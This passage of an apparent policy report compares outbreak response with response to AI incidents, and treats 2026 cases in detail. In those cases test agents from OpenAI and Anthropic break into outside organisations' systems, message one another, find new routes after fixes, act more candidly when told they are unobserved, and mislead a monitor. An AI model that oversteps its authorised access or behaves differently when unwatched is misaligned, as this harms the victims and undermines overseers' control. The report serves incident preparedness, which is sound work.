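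The study's emphasis on existing institutions fits the other cases here well. The EU could buy vaccines together because it already had a commission, a budget and courts. The argument that harm should strike all the major powers equally is less convincing. The 2008 crisis did not, since China's economy kept growing fast and Canada's banks survived. Chernobyl, which the study also cites as a success, was a Soviet accident with an obvious culprit, yet within five months states had adopted a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents.

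With only three cases, the study cannot separate the effects of its four factors, and its measure of success shifts between cases, from global rules to reforms in one country. It also understates what COVID-19 produced, if one counts the amended International Health Regulations, though Wilkinson and colleagues are right that the Pandemic Agreement leaves important commitments on vaccines and money non-binding. Most of the evidence concerns rules made after a crisis, and even the successful case looks worse during the crisis itself. In November 2008 the G20 leaders promised not to raise new trade barriers, but by the following March the World Bank found that 17 of the 20 had done so.

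A crisis can therefore make cooperation possible, but there is no good reason to expect it to. If an AI agent from one country damaged another, the situation would resemble COVID-19 more than the banking collapse, because one country would be under suspicion from the first day and would hold most of the evidence. Chernobyl is a more hopeful comparison, because it shows that even a rival at fault may accept a duty to warn. The International Atomic Energy Agency hosted the talks that followed the accident, and diplomats worked from guidelines it had published a year earlier, in 1985, on which nuclear events states should report and how. AI has no such agency, and the international network of government AI institutes started in 2024 without China. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance. A draft for the US-China channel could start by defining an incident and naming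 two offices to take calls.

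## Responding when an AI system is the source of the harm

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that agents they were training or testing had acted on other organisations' computers without permission. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. The known damage was mostly small, but these incidents are the best evidence so far of how fast developers notice such events and tell the people affected.

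| Event | Date of event | Developer knew | Victim or authorities heard | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed within days and told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI contacted it on 20 July | Breach: 16 July. Source: 21 July |
| OpenAI breach of Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | By October |
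| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Two on 27 July; the third still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| A fourth Anthropic break-in | January | August | By September | September |
| Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa forms | One in May 2026, 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 | By 8 October | 8 October | By 9 October |

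Sources disagree on the year of the 19 visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to August 2025, citing a State Department official, while the Greek edition of HuffPost gives August 2026 in *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. The department therefore learned of them either about 14 months or about two months later.

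The table is also far from complete. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such cases between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Its writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the true number at more than 80. Mitiga gains from a high estimate, but disclosures certainly omit any cases the AI companies haven't found.

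### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before its agents got there, according to OpenAI's technical report:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
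- On 5 July, a second alert led responders to find that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the faults it knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents reached the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face over the following weekend.

The people who saw these signs investigated them, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, saying the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The main failure was in getting the facts from the people who had them to the people who could have stopped the tests, much as a report of unexplained pneumonia can sit in a district office.

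Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It closed the security holes, replaced the stolen credentials, reported the attack to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the attacker as a system of AI agents, but Hugging Face did not know which model the system used or who ran it. OpenAI knew that its own agents had misbehaved, but the two companies did not connect that misbehaviour to the attack for another four days.

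OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. It learned this when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

A simple routine could shorten this kind of gap. If a victim reported an attack by unidentified agents, every frontier developer would search its recent records and, within a day, tell a common contact point whether it had found a match. WHO similarly asks governments to verify rumours. The search might miss things, and a developer might lie, but in July 2026 an honest report would probably have identified the source several days sooner.

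Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records of the attack looked like an attempt to carry one out. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and says the work took hours instead of days. It advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one.

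METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reviewed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins after both alerts and ends a week before OpenAI recognised its own agents. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions that matter most to coordination.

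### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began its search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By Friday it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, and on Monday it told its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations.

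The tests should have had no internet connection, but they had one because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about how the systems were set up, and neither had checked. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing and might never have found out without the search. A developer can therefore be the only source of warning, as a provincial laboratory can be in an outbreak.

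Anthropic moved much faster than in later cases, but it waited over a weekend to tell organisations that software had taken passwords or data from them. Stopping the tests prevented new break-ins but could not make the stolen passwords safe. The victims had to do that themselves, and they couldn't start until they knew about the theft.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found test runs it had missed, including a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, which found no other case as serious. A first count of victims, like a first count of patients, is likely to be too low because investigators start where they expect to find something.

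Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July the company described the incidents as mainly operational failures, since the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements. After more tests, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless. If a wrong network setting is the only cause, fixing it solves the problem, but if the model is also at fault, other tests that use the same model need checking.

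### What slowed the smaller cases

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip and nine more to tell the Philadelphia police. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by at most eight days, while better monitoring could have shortened it by more than two months. A spam filter had stopped the tip before homicide detectives saw it.

Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, took 84 days to report the breach. That total does not separate the delay in noticing the breach from the delay in reporting it, and the two need different remedies. TechRadar adds that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

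Developers also have to find the right person to tell. Anthropic could not reach one of its three victims for at least three days. A small company may not publish a security contact, and it may mistake a message about an escaped AI model for a scam. Developers could ask a national cyber agency to introduce them, because the agency already has contacts and people are more likely to believe it.

Australia's experience also raises the question of whether a foreign government can count on being told about an incident at all. American rules and the Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure call for a developer to inform American officials. The channel between the United States and China would link only those two countries. An ally with a breached health portal has to rely on the developer to notify it voluntarily or on an American agency to pass the message on.

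### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices build on guidance for ordinary cyber incidents and implement part of the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov.

The agencies define two kinds of event, according to the National Law Review. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

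Whereas an ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system or its information, a control incident originates in the AI system. As Hoefer points out, such an event counts as a control incident even if it affects no one outside the company. This definition is a much better basis for early warning than the laws that apply only after death or serious injury, because the events at OpenAI in late June would already have qualified.

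The word "uninstructed" can be hard to apply. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, or has planted a secret trigger in the model, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. But in the first hour nobody may know whether an attacker was involved. Anthropic's break-ins are hard to classify for another reason. Its models had orders to break into a target, and the prompts did not say which systems were off limits. The models clearly went outside the task Anthropic intended, but a lawyer could argue that they followed their instructions. Developers would do better to report first and classify the event once they know the cause.

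The ten practices fall into five stages:

- Prepare: give agents access only to what they need, build ways to stop them quickly, assess the risks before each run, and hold drills.
- Detect: define what each agent may do, monitor it at several levels, and keep the monitors and their records out of its reach.
- Respond: shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, and preserve the evidence. People should check the key facts, with help from models of a different family.
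- Recover: rebuild from clean copies, confirm that the containment works, and only then restart.
- Report: inform victims, the government and, where appropriate, the public. This continues through all the other stages.

### Whom to notify

Under the practices, a developer should tell everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those that the agents only used on the way to another target. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI (2026) had found by 28 July that its agents had also used accounts on four other services, including one as a relay and another to store data. The owners of such accounts are easy to overlook because their loss looks trivial beside the main breach, but they may hold evidence or still have an intruder in their systems.

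A developer should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own response teams. It must first meet any legal duty to report to CISA and others. It can then volunteer details to NIST's testing centre and the NSA's AI security centre, including the agent's unauthorised actions and the likely reasons for them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for public disclosure as early as feasible, which leaves the developer to judge when that is.

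The advice may conflict with companies' legal precautions. The National Law Review article, written by a law firm, notes that the practices do not mention legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. It advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That is sensible for the company, but a transcript that has to pass legal review reaches the victim later. One way to avoid the delay is to send the victim the network addresses, account names and times they need the same day, and put the account of who made which mistake in a separate document that lawyers can review first.

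TechRadar's writer objects that the practices address organisations that train and test agents, although none of the victims was doing so when the agents struck. The objection is fair in that a hospital that finds an unknown agent in its network will learn little from the practices about what to do next. But the practices do ask developers to notify victims and to set up channels through which outsiders can report problems, so it would be wrong to say that they ignore victims altogether. Those channels might have helped Hugging Face, though it would first have had to guess which developer to contact.

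### What a drill should test

The recommended practices include drills and a system for scoring incident severity. The alert of 27 June would make a good test case. Organisers of a drill could give on-call staff the same facts on a Saturday night and observe whether they stop the test, whom they wake, and whether they ask if other agents are doing the same thing. The staff would need to know beforehand that they may stop a run without permission and will not be punished for a false alarm.

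The drill should then extend beyond the company. Anthropic's problem began with a misunderstanding between two companies, so a partner such as Irregular would have to take part. The players could also try to reach the security team of a real organisation that has agreed to join in. The organisers could learn most of what matters by measuring how long the agents take to stop after the alert, and how long after that the victim has a usable list of affected accounts.

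### Deciding to restart

The most serious error in the Hugging Face case may have been the decision to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise two days earlier and had closed the routes it knew about. The agents then used a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software.

Under the federal practices, an organisation should restart the AI system only when its senior leaders accept the risk. Before then, the organisation should check that its monitors, records, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. It should also write down the decision and the risk it has accepted.

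Replaying the incident is a useful test, but it would not have been enough in July. OpenAI's repairs might well have passed, because they closed the old route and the agents took a new one. A better test is to assume that the agents will find another way out and measure how soon someone would notice and stop them. Operators following the practices would already expect agents to find faults often, so it makes sense to run both tests.

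The decision rule from the earlier section on declaring emergencies helps to show how cautious the leaders should be. Suppose that keeping a test closed for another week costs the developer $200,000 and might prevent a breach that would cost $20 million in total. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of that breach is above 1%. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, waiting is worthwhile for the company only if the chance is above 10%. Between 1% and 10%, a leader who looks after the company's interests will therefore restart too early. Liability for damage would narrow this gap, as would an outside reviewer who can object.

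Anthropic set a clearer condition in October. HuffPost reports that it had already cut some high-risk tests off from the live internet, and that it extended this to all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. An outsider could still ask what "reliably" means and who decides, but the condition depends on Anthropic's ability to notice the next incident, which OpenAI lacked on 7 July.

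Training also complicates a restart, because a model can learn from what happened during the incident. Some of the agents that reached Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had trained while agents had the unintended message channel and internet access. The practices include "training-safe recovery", which means the repair must neither reward the bad behaviour nor teach the model to make it harder to detect. Outbreak control has no close equivalent, because a vaccine campaign can put pressure on a virus to evolve, but health officials do not train the virus.

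### Gaps found at the NIST workshop

More than 400 people from government, companies, universities and civil society attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. NIST published its report in November. ExecutiveGov describes several gaps that the summer's events had by then illustrated:

- Monitoring: ordinary security tools watch networks, devices and logins. They may miss a change in how a model behaves, or an action that an agent had the technical permission to take but should not have taken.
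- Containment: disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use many tools and services. Responders may have to cancel its permissions and credentials everywhere at once.
- Evidence: a model can respond differently to the same input, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. They depend on records made at the time.
- Contracts: model developers, resellers and cloud companies each control some of the records and some of the means of repair. A customer needs a contract that obliges them to give notice and keep evidence.

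The last gap is the easiest to close and requires no new technology. A contract between a developer and a testing partner could state who checks the internet connection before each run, who can stop the run, and how many hours each party has to tell the other about a problem. Public agencies could put the same terms in their own purchase contracts, but a small buyer has little power to make a large AI company accept them.

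MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* also reports a warning from the workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. NIST is considering splitting its revised guidance into two parts, one on cyber incidents that involve AI and the other on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also plans a standing group to exchange lessons and run exercises. Most of this work is still to come. A Senate bill from September would create a five-member board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, but it would have no power to regulate.

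NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the workshop, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety information among many parties from a formal report to a designated authority. The distinction is useful because the two need different speeds. A list of stolen passwords has to be reported immediately, but a lesson about test design can be shared across the industry a month later.

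### Plans for losing control

In the Hugging Face breach, the company's security team stopped the agents in its systems before anyone knew whose they were. Several plans cover the harder case in which people cannot reliably stop the AI system.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, divides the early response to such an emergency into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Developers would watch for agreed warning signs and report them, and staff who raised concerns would have legal protection. Governments and developers would agree in advance which signs require escalation and how to contain a system, and would practise together. The plan is sensible, but it relies heavily on the developer to escalate, and OpenAI's staff failed to do that even within their own company.

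A second RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers a much later stage, when a hostile AI system has spread across the world's computers. It examines three drastic measures that governments would then have to consider: high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics; a global internet shutdown; and specialised software that would hunt the system or compete with it for computing power. All have grave drawbacks. For example, an internet shutdown would cut the communications that responders need, and the pulse would destroy hospital equipment along with the target. The paper is useful mainly for showing how much a government should be willing to sacrifice to act sooner.

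*Preparing for AI security incidents*, by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, focuses on the government's powers. It proposes letting ministers demand information from AI companies and restrict access to a model in an emergency. These powers would fill the gap in British law between ordinary regulation and the emergency powers of the Civil Contingencies Act. Ministers would still need someone who could tell them within hours which model to restrict.

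In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues (2025) focus more on preparation before an emergency. They grade events by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The incidents of 2026 would be deviations on this scale. Stix and colleagues worry that society could drift into a state in which AI systems have the means to cause bounded or strict loss of control, and a malfunction or a badly aligned model would be enough to trigger it.

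Their main remedy is to limit where people use an AI system, which tools it has and what it may do without approval. Developers and the organisations that deploy the systems can set these limits now, without first working out how to measure a model's intentions. Governments would add emergency planning. The 2026 evidence partly supports this emphasis, since Anthropic believes its four break-ins would not have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. The OpenAI case is less encouraging, because the agents got past the limits that were in place.

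These plans mostly complement one another. Their greatest shared weakness is the handover from the company to the state. A developer can stop its own test within minutes, and a government can in principle compel several companies to act, but there is a period between the two when the developer has lost track of an agent and officials don't yet know it exists. Wasil and colleagues' plan for an escaping system allows 48 hours to halt it and gather experts. OpenAI took longer than that just to establish that the agents in Hugging Face's systems were its own.

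### Where the comparison with outbreaks holds

Emergencies caused by AI systems most resemble pandemics in their early uncertainty. Hugging Face did not know on 16 July whether the intruder had affected any customer data, and Anthropic's first account was wrong about the number of incidents and partly wrong about their cause. As with a new virus, responders have to act on an account of the situation that they expect to correct, and they should mark which parts are guesses.

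An AI incident can also grow much as an outbreak does. When one of OpenAI's agents learned something useful, it left a message, and agents in other tests used the information. A malicious software package that an Anthropic model published was available for only about an hour, but 15 systems installed it. None of these agents is known to have copied itself to new machines, but both cases show why responders should ask at once who or what else has been in contact with the source. The practices' instruction to investigate similar agents is a form of contact tracing.

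Reluctance to report is the third resemblance, though the 2026 record is mixed. Anthropic looked for incidents that the victims had not noticed and published them, which helped damage its own reputation. Competitors' conduct gave it a reason to look good, and other developers may have kept quiet. The long delays were partly due to poor detection, so they do not prove concealment. But a developer that expects lawsuits has an incentive not to search too hard, just as a region that depends on tourists has little reason to test for a new disease. Requiring companies to report what they know will not solve this problem unless they are also required to search for incidents.

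### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference from a pandemic is speed. If the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's records were spread evenly over the three days of the breach, there was one about every 15 seconds. During a one-hour meeting of officials, the agents would have taken about 240 more steps. A COVID-19 outbreak that doubled every three days would have grown by about 1% in that hour. A committee that can direct the response to an epidemic is therefore too slow to direct the first stage of the response to an agent. Someone on duty or an automatic control has to stop the agent first, and the committee can then decide whether to let it continue.

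Attribution also matters earlier in an AI incident than in a pandemic. Doctors can treat patients and cities can close schools without knowing where a virus came from, and investigators can spend years looking for its origin. Hugging Face could repair its own systems without knowing who had attacked it, but only the operator could shut the agents down at their source, and until 20 July neither company knew who that was. Finding the operator is therefore part of the emergency response to an AI incident, because a shutdown at the source is the quickest way to end the harm.

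An AI system that causes harm may also react to the response. After OpenAI closed one route, its agents found another within days. They were pursuing their test and, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to defeat the responders. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide evidence or escape oversight, but the model in its most worrying case was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of the company's new monitors would have missed that incident because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A virus also changes in response to control measures, but an AI agent may be able to read the response plan, so responders should keep their discussions off any system it might reach. They should also verify the agent's explanations.

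The fourth difference favours AI responders. A few firms run most of the strongest models on computers they control or rent, so they can sometimes shut off the source of the harm completely, which health authorities cannot do with a virus. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face breach. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that on 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop supplying two new models to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and that Anthropic took them offline for all users the same day.

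Lutnick's order is a weaker precedent than it looks. He relied on a 2018 export control law that the department had never used this way, and experts doubted that it covers models that customers use over the internet. Anthropic complied anyway, perhaps because it was negotiating with the government and had a lot to lose. The order concerned a suspected weakness in the models' safeguards, so nobody had to find an escaped agent. A sudden shutdown can also cause harm. If Hugging Face had been relying on a commercial model to trace its intruder, an order to switch off that model could have stopped the investigation.

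The advantage also shrinks quickly as copies spread. Suppose each company hosting a copy has an independent 90% chance of removing it within a day. The chance that every copy is gone by then is 73% with three companies (0.9³) and 12% with 20 (0.9²⁰). Epidemic control can work without finding every infected person. If each would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks when measures prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. But an agent that can copy itself on purpose might start again from a single surviving copy.

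Outbreak plans remain a good source for reporting duties, shared contact points and ways of making decisions under uncertainty. But they are a poor guide to the first hour of an AI emergency, when the most useful person may be an engineer at the developer who is allowed to stop the AI agents without first getting approval.

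## Why capacity is lost between crises, and whether it can be measured

Emergency teams struggle to show their value in a year without a major crisis. If their work stopped an outbreak early, hardly anyone hears of it, and if no outbreak threatened, they look unnecessary. Their salaries still appear in every budget, so the teams are easy to cut.

Suppose a standing outbreak team costs $10 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of damage in an epidemic, which has a 3% chance of happening each year. The team would prevent an average of $30 million of damage a year, three times its cost. But a minister who stays in post for two years has a 94% chance (0.97²) of leaving before an epidemic happens. Closing the team would most likely save that minister's department $20 million without any visible harm.

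Voters do little to prevent the loss of capacity between crises. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with presidential votes from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. The study covers only natural disasters in one country, but it directly tests whether voters reward preparedness, which few studies do.

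### The same problem in AI companies

Mengesha applies this reasoning to frontier developers. A developer that delays a release or keeps staff on standby pays the whole cost, while its competitors, its customers and the public share the benefit. Each company would therefore prefer that the others take these precautions. Companies also gain from keeping their plans vague, because a written trigger for action limits what managers can later offer regulators and what they can do to keep up with a competitor.

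Mengesha adds that readiness decays when monitoring lacks steady funding and specialists. Monitoring then shrinks to occasional check-ins that give no useful warning, which makes the system look even less worth paying for.

The argument is conceptual and includes no original data. It depends on the assumptions that a developer bears only a small part of the harm its systems cause and that nobody pays it to be ready. Both conditions can change. A company whose agents break into other firms' systems may lose customers and face lawsuits, so some readiness pays for itself. A hospital or bank might also pay extra for a model whose developer responds quickly to incidents, but only if it could identify such developers. Mengesha proposes changing the incentives by giving companies with good response plans easier access to public computing or government contracts, and by making them forfeit a bond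 if they fail to act when their own trigger is met.

### WHO before Ebola

Donors earmark most of WHO's money for particular programmes, and after the financial crisis of 2008 few of them chose outbreak response. WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises fell from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15, while its total budget barely changed. WHO dissolved its department for epidemics and pandemics and divided the work among other departments. Experienced specialists left, and it lost a network of anthropologists who had helped outbreak teams work with local communities.

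WHO's member states approved the smaller budget in May 2013, ten months before Guinea reported Ebola. The cuts help explain why WHO had so few people to send, but they do not fully explain why it was late to declare an emergency. WHO created a new emergencies programme in 2016.

### The White House pandemic office

After the same epidemic, President Obama's National Security Council set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence. In May 2018 John Bolton, then President Trump's national security adviser, merged it with the staff who worked on weapons proliferation. The directorate's head, Timothy Ziemer, left the White House.

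*Structured to Fail* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2021) argues that dismantling the structures built after earlier outbreaks weakened the government's ability to coordinate public and private action against COVID-19. In March 2020, Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, had rejected the claim that the White House dissolved the office. He said biodefence experts had kept doing the work and the merger had removed duplication.

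The evidence supports part of Morrison's defence. The New York Times reported that the council's staff received warnings in early January 2020 and were discussing within weeks whether to keep Americans at home. The council still had the expertise, but it no longer had a senior official whose only job was to coordinate departments' response to outbreaks. Such an official might not have achieved much, because Trump also received warnings from other advisers that January and played down the threat in public. Camacho and Glicksman themselves treat organisation as one cause among several.

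In December 2022, Congress tried to make the next office harder to close by establishing it in law. By 2025, press reports described that office as nearly empty. A law requiring an office to exist has little effect if the president does not staff the office. Camacho and Glicksman suggest letting several agencies' planning duties overlap and giving each agency a distinct task in the response. The overlap would at least reduce the damage when one office closes.

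### Britain's preparations for a no-deal Brexit

Britain lost capacity without abolishing anything, because from 2018 the government moved staff from other emergency work to prepare for a possible exit from the European Union without an agreement. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to these preparations. The board responsible for pandemic influenza readiness did not meet for a year from November 2018.

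Ministers had a reasonable case for this, because a no-deal exit had a known date and could have disrupted medicine supplies within days. Some of the work also helped in 2020, since departments had learned how medical goods reached the country and had more people with crisis experience. The arrangement was weak because one small group of planners covered both risks. A government can guard against this by deciding in advance which pandemic work must continue during another emergency and giving the people who do it no other duties.

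### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

| Body | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, staff | 9,401 posts in January 2025 | About 2,400 fewer expected by June 2026 |
| WHO, budget for 2026–27 | $5.3 billion proposed | $4.2 billion approved |
| US health department | 82,000 staff in early 2025 | 62,000 planned |
| CDC, part of that department | | About 2,400 fewer planned in March 2025 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | About 3,400 staff in early 2025 | About 2,400 by the end of the year |

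The American withdrawal was the largest single cause of WHO's losses, though other donors also reduced their aid. The US health department said its cuts would return CDC to its core task of dealing with epidemics. CDC later rehired some of the dismissed employees, so the planned figures don't exactly match its losses. CISA lost almost 30% of its staff within a year. It also stopped funding a centre that American states and cities used to share warnings of cyber attacks. Several of the proposals for AI emergencies described earlier depend on CISA.

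Staff numbers alone do not measure how much coordination has suffered. WHO declared the Ebola emergency of May 2026 within two days, even though it had already made most of its cuts. A smaller organisation may still act as quickly at the start but run short of staff later, because a few well-informed people can declare an emergency, while tracing contacts in a war zone takes hundreds.

Conversely, a team can stay the same size while losing its experience. If a fifth of the team leaves each year and new recruits replace them, 33% of the members who worked in the last crisis remain after five years (0.8⁵), and 3% after sixteen.

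### South Korea after MERS

South Korea's outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in 2015 began with one traveller, who visited several hospitals before doctors diagnosed him. The government refused to name the affected hospitals for 18 days after his diagnosis, so patients and doctors could not tell where the danger was. One infected man in a crowded emergency department in Seoul passed the virus to about 80 people. In all, 186 people fell ill and 38 died.

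The National Assembly changed the law within weeks of the peak. The new law required the government to tell the public where infected people had been, and it allowed health officials to obtain location and credit card records to trace contacts. It also required at least 30 outbreak investigators at the health ministry and at least two in each province. In 2015 most investigators had been young doctors doing their military service. The government then raised the head of KCDC, the public health agency, to vice-minister and gave the agency a 24-hour operations centre. From 2016 regulators could authorise a new test quickly in an emergency.

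These changes saved time in 2020. South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January, met with test manufacturers on 27 January, and authorised the first commercial test on 4 February, 15 days after the first case. The United States announced its first case on 21 January and took 39 days to let qualified laboratories use their own tests without prior review.

South Korea's human rights commission objected to how the powers were used, because the published movements of patients were sometimes detailed enough to identify them. The reforms also left gaps, such as the shortage of hospital beds in Daegu. And only five years passed between MERS and COVID-19, so the country had little time to forget what it had learned. Canada had a longer gap. It built up its public health agency after SARS in 2003, but its network for spotting foreign outbreaks stopped sending international alerts in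 May 2019, after managers began to require senior approval for each one.

South Korea probably kept more of its capacity because the law fixed a minimum number of investigators and the memory of MERS was fresh, though it is impossible to tell from one country which mattered more. Regular use is another way to keep capacity. The National Academies' *Coordination, Government, and Leadership* (2023), the record of a workshop on American pandemic experience, describes a centre in Washington State that finds beds for patients when a hospital is full. For 18 months a few people handled about 200 requests with a spreadsheet and a shared mobile phone. After the Delta variant arrived, the centre received 3,600. Almost three-quarters of requests came from rural hospitals with no larger partner to call. The state kept the centre open after the surges so that hospital staff would stay used to working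 with one another.

But a meeting place for hospitals does not replace staff. Kathy Lofy, the state's former health officer, said that only three people worked in the state programme on infections in care facilities, and that the shortage of people and supplies was a bigger problem than coordination.

### Ranking countries by preparedness

If a government could measure its readiness, it could see the effect of a cut before the next crisis. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which two American research organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, the United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was just over 40.

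The GHS Index's *United States* profile gave the country 100 out of 100 for its laboratory systems, but four months later American laboratories were waiting for a working test. The profile also gave it 100 for emergency planning, 66.7 for emergency response operations and 0 for exercising response plans, so the top-ranked country did worst on an item close to coordination. The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* points out that first place never meant adequate preparation, and that capacity is not enough if leaders fail to use it.

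Early studies found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had more COVID-19 deaths, but the timing of these studies was misleading. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was negative (−0.55). Because the result for the same countries depended on the date, the index needs to be tested over a longer period.

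### The Lancet study and trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in The Lancet, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It estimated how many people had caught the virus in each country and what share of them had died, and adjusted both figures for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as income, altitude and the age of the population. Neither the GHS Index nor the Joint External Evaluation, a WHO-organised review of countries' capacities, had a meaningful association with either outcome.

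Higher trust was associated with fewer infections. If every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, which stood at about the 75th percentile, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%). The same comparison for trust between people gives 40.3% fewer infections (24.3% to 51.4%). Among the richer countries where vaccines were available, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their people. But trust had no significant association with the share of infected people who died.

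Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge that these figures hold only if trust caused the difference. They tested each factor separately, and countries with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption, which may explain part of the apparent effect of trust. Some of the trust surveys date from 2020 and 2021, when a successful response could itself have raised trust. The infection figures come largely from models and range from 1 infection per 1,000 people in China to 988 in Afghanistan. About 60% of the variation between countries remained unexplained.

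The result therefore supports honest communication and work with local communities, which are sensible for other reasons too, but it does not mean that a trust campaign would cut infections by 40%. The experience of Sweden and Australia, described earlier, also suggests that trust is neither enough nor always necessary at the start.

### The reanalysis of excess deaths

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a different answer by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. These do not depend on how many people a country tests. To allow for age, they calculated this ratio for 183 countries:

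excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate

A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as the country's age structure would predict at American rates. Before this adjustment for age, the index had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths (0.11). After it, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have lower ratios. With income held constant, countries that scored five points higher had a ratio 0.21 lower on average. The world average was 1.79.

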